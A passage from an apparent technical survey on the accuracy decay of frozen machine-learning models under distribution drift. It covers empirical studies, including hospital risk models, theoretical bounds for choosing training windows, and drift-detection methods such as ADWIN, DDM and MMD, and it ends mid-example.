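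The frozen encoders lost less accuracy than the CNNs on average, but they lost more with training portraits up to 1944. At that cutoff, the CNNs fell from 97.0% to 80.3% on later years, a loss of 16.7 points, while the frozen encoders fell from 88.6% to 67.2%, a loss of 21.4 points. The encoders look steadier overall partly because the averages include very early cutoffs. Models of every design trained only on portraits from 1905 scored around 50% on later years because they had learned almost nothing, so they had little accuracy to lose.

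At later cutoffs, accuracy often rose after the cutoff year instead of falling. CNNs trained up to 1978 scored 5.3 points higher on the following years than on 1978. The weights were fixed, so the later portraits must have been easier for the networks.

Differences in the models' starting errors don't explain the result on the reviews. All the models there were far from the error of 2 that comes from guessing, and their order is the same in the last column of the table, where the recurrent network lost the largest share of its advantage over guessing and DeBERTa-v3 the smallest. But on the abstracts, DeBERTa-v3 had the second-largest decay of all 20 models, behind ELECTRA, another frozen encoder, which lost 7.3 points. Freezing a pretrained encoder does not reliably slow decay, and neither does choosing a particular encoder, since the same one can decay the least on one task and be among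 those that decay the most on another.

Pretraining creates a second difficulty, because encoders may have learned from text written in the years treated as the future. A model "trained through 2008" on the abstracts uses RoBERTa, which was released in 2019 and pretrained on text from the intervening years. The model's final layers were trained on no labelled papers from after 2008, but its word representations may already suit terms that were rare or unknown then. Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge this in part, noting that RoBERTa had learned the vocabulary before any of their models were trained on the abstracts. Their matrices for text may therefore understate how much accuracy a system would lose if it were built entirely from data available at the cutoff.

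This cannot explain the whole difference between models on the reviews, because the trained networks used RoBERTa too. A frozen RoBERTa with a small final layer had a decay of 0.088, compared with 0.090 to 0.094 for transformers that used RoBERTa's word representations and 0.106 to 0.128 for recurrent networks that used them. Since all of them used the same pretrained material, the extra decay of the recurrent networks must come from the layers on top. On the portraits, the encoders lost more than the CNNs at the 1944 cutoff, even though they had probably learned from photographs taken long after that year.

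A cleaner comparison would use encoders whose own training data stop at each cutoff. The closest available substitute is the set of models trained on reviews up to the first half of 2020, after RoBERTa's release. Their average decay was 0.094 for recurrent networks and 0.073 for frozen encoders, a difference of 0.021, compared with 0.111 at the 2014 cutoff. The difference would be expected to narrow if knowledge of later years had helped the encoders, but the 2020 models also had more training data and fewer years after their cutoff. Some of the encoders, including ModernBERT, are also newer than 2020.

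Size also complicates the comparison between families, because the smallest CNN and residual network decayed less than their larger versions and Holzinger and Colletti did not match the families for size.

For someone choosing a network, its score on later data matters more than how much accuracy it loses. The large CNN lost almost twice as many points as the small multilayer perceptron but was still 17 points ahead on later portraits. On the reviews, the small transformer had nearly the lowest error within the training period and the lowest afterwards. A more accurate network can fall behind if its training data are few and old. When trained only on reviews from the first half of 2014, recurrent networks started with a slightly lower error than word-averaging networks (0.859 against 0.876) but had a higher average error on later reviews (1.101 against 0.993). Such reversals are a reason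 to compare models at the age they will reach before replacement, not only when training ends.

### Models in hospital use

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed their weights or decision thresholds during that time. AUROC measures how well a system ranks patients by risk. The calibration slope measures whether predicted risks are too extreme, and its ideal value is 1. If the slope is 0.71 and nothing else is wrong, patients with a predicted risk of 80% have an actual risk of about 73%, and those with a predicted risk of 20%, about 27%.

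| System | AUROC: validation, months 0–5, month 6 onward | Calibration slope: same periods |
|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration of inpatients | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: outcomes predicted from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

The drop of 0.02 to 0.07 from validation to later use includes both ageing and the first-day gap. Measured from their first six months of service, the systems lost between 0.01 and 0.04. System D had already lost 0.03 by then, and some of that may have been present at launch. In systems A and B, the ranking of patients barely changed in the first six months, but the predicted risks were already too extreme, which matters on a ward where staff respond when a risk crosses a fixed threshold.

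Calibration tended to be worse when more inputs were missing or late at the time of prediction. It was much less strongly associated with changes in the patients' demographics. In systems A and B, the missing items were mostly recent vital signs, pending lab results and unfinished notes. If these gaps caused the decline, repairing the data feed might restore accuracy without changing the weights, but the study shows only a correlation.

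Kopanitsa also points out that a useful system can make its own statistics look worse. If a sepsis alarm leads doctors to treat a patient early and the patient never develops sepsis, the record contains what looks like a false alarm. The four systems are anonymous and come from one organisation. Their architectures aren't named, so it isn't clear how many are neural networks. There are also no retrained versions to compare them with, so it isn't known how stale they are.

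A much larger record comes from the US Veterans Health Administration, whose Care Assessment Needs score estimates a patient's risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the score's original weights, fitted to data from 2016, to more than five million veterans a year. The score is a logistic regression, not a neural network, but the measurement applies to any frozen model. They found no significant decline between 2016 and 2018. By 2020, however, the share of patients in the highest-scoring tenth who were hospitalized or died within 90 days had fallen to 14.3%, from 18.3% for the 2016 scores.

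This looks like a serious loss of accuracy, but most of it has a simpler cause. This share is the score's precision, which equals

share of all patients with the outcome × share of those whom the score flags / share of all patients flagged.

For the 2016 scores, 3.76% of patients had the outcome and the score flagged about 48% of them, so the precision was 0.0376 × 0.48 / 0.10, or about 18%. For the 2020 scores, 2.97% had the outcome and the score again flagged about 48% of them, so the precision was about 14%. Precision fell because a smaller share of patients had the outcome, at a time when the pandemic had changed how people used hospitals. With new weights, the score could have regained its 2016 precision only by flagging a larger share of the patients with the outcome than it did in 2016.

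Retraining might still have helped with the predicted probabilities. Kolla and colleagues found that they no longer matched actual risks among the highest-risk patients, even though the AUROC stayed stable. The area under the precision-recall curve depends on how common an outcome is. In *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials*, it was 0.881 in the first month of testing and 0.777 over the full year, as the share of denied claims fell from 45% to 33%. The model's AUROC fell by only 0.035.

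Studies that compare fixed and retrained weights side by side come closest to measuring staleness. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* makes this comparison in a simulation on real hospital records. The fixed model's AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while that of a version retrained every week fell from 0.851 to 0.838. Keeping the old weights therefore lowered the 2024 AUROC by 0.039, and a further 0.013 of the decline occurred even with weekly retraining. Most of the fixed model's deterioration came after the start of 2022, when it increasingly underestimated admissions among children with high predicted risks.

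In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a fixed model fell behind a retrained one even though its own score rose. The fixed model's AUROC was 0.860 on the training data from 2016–17 and averaged 0.875 over the next six years, so this figure alone gave no reason to replace the weights. But a version retrained every six months averaged 0.893 over the same period, which means that keeping the old weights lowered the average AUROC by 0.018.

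The slowest decline was in intensive care in Hong Kong. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* reports ten versions of a decision-tree model, each trained on a single year from 2008 to 2017 and all tested on patients from 2018. The results form one column of a drift matrix, with the advantage that later versions were not also trained on the earlier years' data. The model trained on 2017 had an AUROC of 0.878 and the one trained on 2008 had 0.852, so nine extra years lowered the AUROC by less than 0.03. The model trained on 2013 had the highest AUROC, at 0.881.

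## How much past data to train on when the distribution moves

Each of the ten Hong Kong models learned from a single year of patients. Training on five years would have given each model roughly five times as many examples, which would have made its weights depend less on chance. But most of those examples would have been older, and the distribution may have changed since. How far back to go therefore depends on how fast the distribution moves and how many examples the model needs.

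### The basic trade-off

Suppose examples arrive one at a time and a training program fits the weights to the r most recent ones, called the window. The result depends on r and two other quantities, d and Δ.

The first, d, measures the complexity of the set of models that training can choose from. For models that sort inputs into two classes, d is usually the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the models can label in every possible way. For example, each model might split a line at one point and label either side positive and the other negative. Such models can give two points any of the four combinations of labels, but they can't label the middle of three points differently from both its neighbours, so d is 2.

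The second, Δ, limits the drift. From one example to the next, no model's error rate changes by more than Δ.

If training picks the model with the fewest errors in the window, its error rate exceeds the best achievable one by at most

√(d/r) + rΔ,

up to constant factors. The first term is the statistical error, which comes from having a limited sample. The second is the drift error, which arises because the oldest example in the window comes from a distribution up to rΔ away from the current one. The sum is smallest where its slope is zero:

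Δ − ½√d × r^(−3/2) = 0, so r* = (d/(4Δ²))^(1/3).

At r* the statistical error is twice the drift error, and the sum is 3(dΔ/4)^(1/3), or about 1.9(dΔ)^(1/3).

For example, if Δ = 0.00001, a fixed model's error rate can change by at most one percentage point over 1,000 examples. With d = 10 and the constants set to one, the best window is then about 2,900 examples, and the bound is 0.088.

| Window | Statistical error | Drift error | Sum |
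|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.141 | 0.005 | 0.146 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| 2,900 | 0.059 | 0.029 | 0.088 |
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.132 |
| 30,000 | 0.018 | 0.300 | 0.318 |

A window a third of the ideal length raises the bound by only about a quarter, so a rough choice is often good enough. The cube roots also reduce the effect of faster drift. If the distribution moves eight times as fast, the best window shrinks to a quarter of its length and the bound doubles.

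Drift usually depends on elapsed time, but the window is measured in examples. At 1,000 examples a day, the drift in this example is one percentage point a day and the best window covers about three days. If 8,000 examples arrive each day and the daily drift stays the same, Δ falls to an eighth. The best window then grows to about 11,700 examples but covers only a day and a half, and the bound halves to 0.044. Other things being equal, a system that receives more examples per day should train on a shorter period.

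If nobody retrains the weights, the bound grows to 0.088 + kΔ after k more examples, so it reaches a tolerance of 0.12 after roughly 3,200 examples. That figure depends on setting the constants to one. The frozen model's error rate can rise by Δ per example while the best achievable rate falls by Δ, and counting both changes would halve the time to 1,600 examples. The calculation illustrates how the quantities interact. It does not predict how long any real network's weights would stay valid, because its inputs are invented and the bound describes the worst case.

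Late answers have a similar effect. If the correct answers arrive k examples late, every possible window is k examples older. This adds kΔ to the bound whatever the value of r, so the best window length stays the same but gives a worse result.

### Where the bounds come from

Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, introduced the problem through the story of Rip van Winkle, the fairy-tale character who slept for 20 years. In their version he wakes at intervals, judges one new case, and learns the right answer just before he falls asleep again. They asked how long he can nap before his knowledge of the world is out of date.

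In the mathematical version, the inputs always come from the same distribution, but the rule for the correct answers changes. Two consecutive rules disagree on a random input with probability at most Δ. Helmbold and Long's algorithm uses only the last (d/ε) × log(1/ε) examples, up to a constant factor, and picks the model that disagrees with the fewest of them. Its error rate stays below ε if Δ is at most a constant times ε²/(d ln(1/ε)). They also proved that when the models are linear classifiers or rectangular boxes, no algorithm can keep its error rate below ε if Δ exceeds a constant times ε²/d. Solving Δ = ε²/d for ε gives an error of √(dΔ), which is smaller than (dΔ)^(1/3) when dΔ is below 1.

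The error is smaller because Helmbold and Long assumed that some model in the class is always right, which makes bad models easy to rule out. A model with a 1% error rate has less than a 1% chance of getting 500 examples in a row right, so 500 examples are usually enough to rule it out. If even the best model is wrong 30% of the time, 500 examples are not enough to distinguish it from one that is wrong 31% of the time, because chance alone moves the measured error rate by about two points.

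If the class contains an exactly right model, the statistical error is therefore about d/r instead of √(d/r). Minimising d/r + rΔ gives a window of √(d/Δ) and a bound of 2√(dΔ). For d = 10 and Δ = 0.00001, the window is 1,000 examples and the bound is 0.02, compared with 2,900 and 0.088 before. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) credits Long (1999) with the best general result of this kind, which removed the logarithm from Helmbold and Long's condition.

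Bartlett (1992), in *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*, let the distribution of the examples change instead. His error bound initially falls as d/t, where t is the number of examples, then levels off at order d^(2/3)Δ^(1/2), and more examples do not lower it further. He also considered the case where inputs and answers change together and no model in the class is always right.

For that harder case, Barve and Long proved in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (1996) that an algorithm can stay within ε of the best model if Δ is at most of the order of ε³/(d log(1/ε)), and that no algorithm can if Δ is above the order of ε³/d. Apart from the logarithm, both conditions match the (dΔ)^(1/3) derived above. Barve and Long also treated a fixed rule with noise-free answers and drifting inputs, which is covariate shift with a well-specified model. The ε² condition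 applies there, and any algorithm that fits all the examples is sufficient. There is no reason to discard old data in this case, because every old answer is still correct.

Few real tasks have a perfect rule, but the cube root does not always apply without one. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies labels that follow a rule in the class, except that each is flipped at random with probability at most η < 1/2. The excess error is then of the order of √(dΔ/(1 − 2η)), up to logarithmic factors. The cube root is unavoidable only if the labels can depart arbitrarily from the best model.

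However, the method that achieves the smaller error can take exponentially long to run. For linear classifiers whose inputs stay a minimum distance from the boundary, Ma and colleagues give a fast algorithm whose error exceeds η by an amount that grows with Δ^(1/3). They also present evidence that no fast algorithm can do better, so the cube root is the more realistic guide even when the noise is well behaved.

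### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

The formula for r* requires Δ, which nobody knows in advance. Scholz and Klinkenberg (2006) point out that any fixed window relies on a strong assumption about the speed of change, and that rules of thumb for adjusting it have many parameters that are hard to tune. The drift often can't be estimated directly either, because there may be only one example from each distribution in the sequence.

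Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, avoid estimating it. Their algorithm tests whether a longer window could still help. It uses an upper limit S(r) on the statistical error that holds for every window it tries, with probability at least 1 − δ:

S(r) = [C₁ + C₂√(2 ln(π²/(6δ))) + C₂√(2 ln(log₂ r + 10))] / √r.

For classifiers, C₁ is of the order of √d and C₂ is a constant. The algorithm then works as follows:

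1. Start with r = 1.
2. Find the largest difference, over all models in the class, between a model's error rate on the last r examples and its error rate on the last 2r. Call it D(r).
3. If D(r) is at most 4S(r), double r and go back to step 2. If fewer than 2r examples exist, stop.
4. If D(r) is larger than 4S(r), stop and keep the current r.

Finally, it trains on the last r examples.

Doubling the window always lowers the bound on the statistical error, and it raises the drift error by no more than the true difference between the two windows. Doubling is therefore safe when D(r) is small. A D(r) above 4S(r) is too large to be due to chance, so the distribution must have moved by more than S(r) somewhere in the last 2r examples. Any window of 2r or more would then contain drift at least as large as the statistical error left when the algorithm stops.

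Mazzetto and Upfal carry out step 2 by solving one training problem instead of testing every model. They take the last 2r examples, reverse the labels of the newer half, and find the model with the fewest errors on the result. Its predictions match the older labels and differ from the newer ones as far as possible. If it gets the original labels wrong for 5% of the older half and 25% of the newer half, its error rate is 25% on the last r examples and 15% on the last 2r, so D(r) is 0.10. The method works for any class that contains the reverse of each of its models.

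With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting error exceeds the best achievable one by no more than a constant times the smallest value, over all windows, of

√(d/r) + (the largest distance between the current distribution and any other in the window) + √(log(log(r + 1)/δ)/r).

This is almost what someone who knew the drift in advance could guarantee. Mazzetto and Upfal also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from constants and the small last term. Without drift, the window keeps doubling until it contains more than half the data. They obtain a similar guarantee for linear regression.

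The second term makes this guarantee stronger than one based on Δ alone. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the labels in two tiny intervals take turns being reversed. Each change affects a fraction Δ of the inputs, but no past rule differs from the current one on more than that fraction. In Webb and colleagues' terms, the drift has a long path length but a small magnitude. With Δ = 0.001, d = 2 and all constants set to one, a method that assumes steady drift would use only 79 examples and have a bound of 0.24. With 100,000 examples and δ = 5%, the adaptive bound is about 0.013.

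The constants matter in practice, though. In the example with d = 10 and Δ = 0.00001, suppose C₁ is √10, C₂ is 1 and δ is 5%. At r = 16,384, steady drift can make the true difference between the two windows at most 0.08, while the threshold is 0.26. With probability at least 95%, the algorithm will therefore double past this point and choose a window of at least 32,768 examples, if that many exist. The best window has 2,900 examples. The simple bound is 0.088 there and 0.35 at 32,768. The guarantee still holds, because the proof allows a constant factor of up to 21. A lower threshold would stop the algorithm sooner, but the proof would no longer cover it.

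Hanneke and colleagues found another way to choose the window when some model in the class is always exactly right. Ignoring logarithms, they take the longest window in which some model makes only about d mistakes. In the same example, the current rule disagrees with about r²Δ/2 of the last r answers, which is 5 for a window of 1,000 and 20 for one of 2,000. The limit of about ten mistakes therefore gives a window near the ideal 1,000, and the algorithm doesn't need to be given Δ. The drift detector ADWIN also compares newer data with older, but it tracks a single number, such as one model's error rate.

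### Where the theory stops for deep networks

The VC dimension of a neural network is usually at least on the order of its number of weights. For d = 1,000,000 and Δ = 0.00001, the best window is about 136,000 examples and the bound is 4.1, which gives no information because an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound would return to 0.088 only if the distribution drifted 100,000 times more slowly. Large networks often learn from far fewer examples than such bounds require, which suggests that the VC dimension greatly overstates how much data they need. The best window, r*, grows with the cube root of d, so overstating d by a factor of 1,000 makes the window ten times too long.

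*An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) shows how to avoid this for a simpler task, estimating how often each of k possible items occurs. The usual limit on the statistical error from r samples is √(k/r). Suppose an online shop has a million products, but 100 of them account for nearly all sales. With 10,000 sales, the usual limit is 10, which is useless, while the true error is closer to √(100/10,000), or 0.1. Mazzetto's method estimates the smaller figure from the sales data, so the shop doesn't have to know in advance how many products matter.

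Comparable limits exist for networks. *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) draws on one that uses quantities measured on the training window instead of the number of weights. These include the size of the hidden layers' outputs and how strongly each layer responds to changes in earlier ones. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm can't simply adopt such a limit, because their proof assumes it is known in advance how fast the limit falls as the window grows. Mazzetto found a proof for his task that doesn't require this, and he expects it to extend to other learning problems.

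A frozen pretrained encoder with a small final layer fits the theory better, provided the encoder was not trained on the examples in the window. Only the final layer then counts towards d. If it is a linear classifier with 768 inputs, d is 769 and the bound for Δ = 0.00001 is 0.37, which is still weak but below 1. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2026) starts from a related assumption, that a single unknown set of features connects the old distribution to the new one. It proves that a learner can then reach high accuracy with far fewer new examples, and notes that bounds based on the distance between two distributions rarely guarantee high accuracy on the new one.

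Another obstacle is that Step 2 of Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm needs the model with the fewest errors on the partly reversed labels, which ordinary network training may not find. If training misses that model, D(r) comes out too small and the window grows too long. Mazzetto and Upfal allow approximate answers only if the maximum error is known.

Real drift is also rarely steady. *Retrieval-Augmented Memory for Online Learning* (2025) measures total drift by summing the distances between consecutive distributions. It also describes drift as periods of constant distribution separated by switches, and treats the two descriptions as equivalent under suitable assumptions. But the best window can differ greatly for the same total. Steady drift of 0.00001 per example adds up to 1 over 100,000 examples, and so does a single sudden, complete change. If that change happened 20,000 examples ago,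 training on everything since then gives a statistical error of 0.022, while a fixed window of 2,900 examples gives 0.059. If it happened 500 examples ago, 83% of the fixed window comes from before the change. No window works well right after such a change, because there are too few new examples.

Even when the distribution changes continuously, how much past data to use depends on whether successive changes go in the same direction. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) considers a linear model whose best weights take a random step with every new task. Training on the last W tasks gives weights whose average squared distance from the current best weights is proportional to W. If all the steps went in the same direction, the squared distance would grow with W² instead, which would favour a shorter window.

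*Regret Minimization With Concept Drift*, by Crammer, Even-Dar and colleagues, presents an algorithm that handles both slow drift and sudden jumps. When the rule to be learned splits a line at one point, the algorithm keeps a range of places where that point could be. It widens the range slightly after every example, to allow for slow drift, and narrows it when an example falls inside. If an example contradicts every point in the range, the rule must have jumped, so the algorithm starts again with the whole line. Some error always remains because the rule can move before the next example, so even someone who knew it exactly could be wrong.

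Old data can also become useful again, but a window of consecutive examples can't take advantage of this. Suppose a shop records 1,000 sales a month and its customers behave the same way every December. At the end of December, the latest month alone gives a statistical error of 0.1 for d = 10, and adding the previous December lowers it to 0.071. A window that reaches back to the previous December must also include the eleven months in between. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm wouldn't reach the previous December if it detected a change in November, because it stops looking further back at the first large difference. They describe earlier methods that give each past example its own weight, but those methods need several examples from each distribution to estimate which periods resemble the present.

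## Detecting that the weights no longer fit

Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm compares newer data with older data to decide how much of it to train on. A team with a network already in use can make similar comparisons to check whether the current weights still fit. The team can test the inputs for changes as soon as they arrive. Once the correct answers are available, it can test whether the network makes more errors than before. Until then, it can try to estimate accuracy from the network's outputs. If a check suggests that the weights no longer fit, the decision to retrain also depends on costs.

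### Changed inputs

A two-sample test measures the difference between two sets of data. It gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution.

For a single numerical input, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, give its statistic as

Z = the largest value of |F_p(z) − F_q(z)| over all z,

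where F_p(z) is the share of old examples at or below z and F_q(z) is the same share among new examples. Suppose 40% of a shop's old customers and 47% of its new ones are 35 or younger, and the gap is no wider at any other age. Then Z is 0.07. With 1,000 customers in each set, chance alone gives a Z above 0.061 only 5% of the time, so the test detects a change at the 5% level.

Most networks have many inputs, and testing 100 unchanged inputs at the 5% level would give five false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, K, and raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/K. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, even if the inputs are related.

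Separate tests can't detect a change in how inputs combine. Suppose an input pair used to be (0, 0) or (1, 1), equally often, and is now (0, 1) or (1, 0). Each number is still 0 half the time, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds nothing. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares whole examples instead:

The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is the average similarity of two old examples, plus the average similarity of two new examples, minus twice the average similarity of an old and a new example.

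Rabanser and colleagues define the similarity of examples a and b as exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between them and σ is the median distance in the pooled data, which is 1 here. Two old examples are identical half the time, with similarity 1, and otherwise lie √2 apart, with similarity 0.135. Their average similarity is 0.568, as it is for two new examples. An old and a new example always lie 1 apart, with similarity 0.368. MMD² is therefore 0.568 + 0.568 − 2 × 0.368 = 0.40, while identical distributions would give 0. To find the p-value, an analyst pools the two sets, splits the pool at random many times, and calculates the fraction of splits whose MMD² is at least as large as the original.

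MMD compares every pair of examples, so its running time grows with the square of the sample size. It also loses sensitivity when each example has many dimensions, and *MAGDiff* (2023) notes that it does not necessarily outperform separate tests.

Rabanser and colleagues simulated shifts in two image datasets and found that testing the outputs of a trained classifier detected them best overall. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers, but a classifier reduces it to ten class probabilities, so the Bonferroni level is 0.005 per test instead of 0.000016. Because many different inputs produce the same output, this method can miss some changes in the inputs.

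Text needs a similar reduction. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) describes a commercial monitoring service and shows how to use it with a language model that turns each text into a list of numbers. The service compares these lists with those of the training texts and raises an alarm if the average similarity falls below a chosen threshold.

### Why a detected change may be harmless

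Inputs can change a great deal without affecting accuracy, as when they cluster where the straight line crosses the parabola. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) describes a real example, found while screening datasets for an experiment on retraining policies. The dataset contained 590,000 transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent, with 428 features each. Dasari split the data at the midpoint in time and compared the halves using Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests. Of the 428 features, 190 had shifted with p-values below 0.001, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. Yet accuracy did not fall consistently when he tried different starting dates, so he rejected the dataset.

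Sample size may explain part of this. With 295,000 transactions on each side of the midpoint, a Z of about 0.005 is enough for a p-value below 0.001. A feature would count as shifted if the share of transactions below some value moved by half a percentage point. The p-values show that the shifts were real, but the shifts may have been small.

Nigenda and colleagues test whether the new data could have come from any distribution within a chosen distance ε of the old one. If ε is 0.05, a shift of 0.005 should not raise an alarm, however many examples there are.

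A large shift can be harmless too. Suppose a lender's share of self-employed applicants rises from 10% to 40%. If the network is wrong about 5% of both self-employed and salaried applicants, its error rate stays at 5%. If it is wrong about 20% of the self-employed and 2% of the salaried, its error rate rises from 3.8% to 9.2%. An input test gives the same result in both cases. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) argues more generally that accuracy depends on how many inputs move into the region where the model makes mistakes, and that no statistic can measure this without correct answers.

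Rabanser and colleagues suggest labeling a few of the most informative inputs. They train a second network, called a domain classifier, to distinguish old inputs from new ones, and test it on examples it was not trained on. If it is right significantly more than half the time, the inputs have changed. A person then labels the inputs that the classifier most confidently identifies as new and checks the original network's accuracy on them. Low accuracy on these inputs is a reason for concern, but it may overstate the overall drop in accuracy because they are the least typical inputs.

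Even a harmless shift can be worth investigating. *MAGDiff* points out that it may be a symptom of wrong assumptions or of a change in how people use the system.

### Changed errors

When correct answers are available, a team can monitor the network's errors directly. Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced the drift detection method, or DDM, which compares the current error rate with the best one so far. It works as follows:

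1. After each example i, compute the error rate so far, p_i, and its standard deviation, s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i).
2. If p_i + s_i is the lowest value yet, store the pair as p_min and s_min.
3. If p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2s_min, issue a warning and start saving examples.
4. If p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 3s_min, declare drift, train a new model on the saved examples and start counting again.

If the error rate falls back after a warning, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm. The calculation relies on a normal approximation that needs more than 30 examples.

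Suppose a network has been wrong on 10% of 1,000 examples, so s_min is about 0.0095. The warning level is 0.119 and the drift level is 0.128. If the error rate then jumps to 20%, the warning comes after about 105 more examples and the drift alarm after about 240. With 10,000 stable examples instead of 1,000, the alarm would take about 640 examples. The levels would be closer to 10%, but each new error would have less effect on the longer average.

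Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial datasets. In one with an abrupt change, a neural network's final error rate was 1.9% with detection and 48.9% without it. In the dataset with gradual change, detection lowered the network's error rate only from 23.3% to 22.5%, but it lowered a decision tree's from 20.5% to 10.9%. Most of the abrupt changes flipped the correct label for every example, which makes them much easier to detect than typical drift in a deployed system.

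On real data about Australian electricity prices, a decision tree trained on the examples DDM selected was wrong on 10.4% of the final day's cases, compared with 18.7% when trained on all the data and 12.5% when trained on the last year. On census data from a single date, where no drift was expected, DDM never raised an alarm.

DDM checks the error rate after every example, so it has many chances to raise a false alarm. The stored minimum may also be low partly by luck, which makes false alarms more likely.

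### ADWIN and its threshold

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced ADWIN, which allows for repeated checks and discards history that no longer matches recent results. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes these steps:

1. Add the newest result to the window, as 1 for an error or 0 for a correct answer.
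2. Split the window at every possible point into n₀ older and n₁ newer results, and compare the two error rates.
3. If the rates differ by more than a threshold, ε_cut, for any split, discard the older part. This counts as a detection.

The threshold is

ε_cut = √(ln(4n/δ)/(2m)), where n = n₀ + n₁ and m = 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁).

The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value by chance. If the results are independent and the true error rate is constant, the probability of a false alarm at any given step is at most δ. The n inside the logarithm accounts for the many possible splits.

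With 250 results in each half and δ = 0.002, m is 125 and ln(4 × 500/0.002) is about 13.8. The threshold is √(13.8/250), or about 0.235, so this split raises an alarm only if the error rates of the two halves differ by at least about 23.5 percentage points.

Dasari used the same δ and a window size of 500 on artificial data where the model's error rate before the drift was about 24%. To trigger an alarm, the newer half of the window would need an error rate of about 47%, close to guessing on a two-way choice. If the error rate rises steadily from 24% to 50% over 1,000 examples, neighbouring halves of 250 differ by only about 6.5 points during the rise, so the model can become useless without triggering an alarm. A longer window helps only a little. With 5,000 pre-drift results in the window, the expected difference reaches the threshold after about 770 of the 1,000 examples, when the error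 rate is already 44%.

ADWIN is also slow to react to moderate jumps in the error rate because it limits false alarms more strictly than DDM does. In the DDM example, where the error rate goes from 10% to 20% after 1,000 stable examples, ADWIN with this threshold needs about 4,200 new examples to detect the change, while DDM needs 240.

In practice, that limit may not hold. On the fraud data that Dasari rejected, ADWIN used up its retraining budget on false alarms before the drift point in 51 of 54 configurations. Dasari blames the rarity of fraud, which he says made the errors too volatile. Rarity alone can't explain the alarms. If a model makes independent errors at a constant rate of 3.5%, the difference between two halves of 250 predictions each has a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points, and a difference of 23.5 points would practically never occur. The errors may have come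 in bursts, as they would if one group of criminals made many similar purchases, or the error rate may have changed well before the date marked as the drift, in which case some of the alarms were not false.

Rare classes can also hide a failure. A fraud model that misses every fraud and raises no false alarms is wrong on only 3.5% of transactions. If its error rate used to be 2%, ADWIN would need about 175,000 results, split evenly between before and after the change, to detect the 1.5-point rise. Monitoring the share of frauds that the model catches would reveal the failure much sooner.

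### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

A classifier usually gives a confidence with each answer, such as 0.9 for "cat". These confidences are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that, for example, answers with confidence 0.9 are right 90% of the time. The average confidence then equals the accuracy. But networks calibrated on old data are often miscalibrated on new data.

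Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed a different estimate, average thresholded confidence (ATC), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). ATC sets a confidence threshold t so that the share of old examples below t equals the network's error rate on those examples, whose correct answers are known. The share of new examples below t is then the estimated error rate on the new data. For instance, if a network is right on 900 of 1,000 old examples and exactly 100 of its answers have confidence below 0.62, t can be set at 0.62. If 180 of 1,000 new answers are below 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

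The table shows the average gap between each estimate and the true accuracy, in percentage points. Both estimates use confidences recalibrated on the old data, and this version of ATC measures confidence by how concentrated the class probabilities are.

| Data | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, collected again | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 |
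| Living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Non-living objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 18.3 |

ATC was consistently better, but its errors are large compared with the losses a monitor must detect. The four hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed lost only a few hundredths of AUROC. AUROC and accuracy are different measures, but an estimate that is typically off by two or three points would be little help in detecting a decline of similar size. ATC was least accurate for new kinds of object within a known class, such as a breed of dog missing from the training data. Deployed systems face this kind of change when new products or new malware families appear.

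### Two worlds with the same data

No method can estimate accuracy correctly for every kind of drift. Suppose 70% of loan applicants are salaried and 30% are self-employed. A network predicts that the salaried will repay and the self-employed will not. In the old data, 90% of the salaried repaid and 80% of the self-employed defaulted, so the network was right 87% of the time. Now consider two possible worlds a year later:

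- In world A, nothing has changed, and the network is still right 87% of the time.
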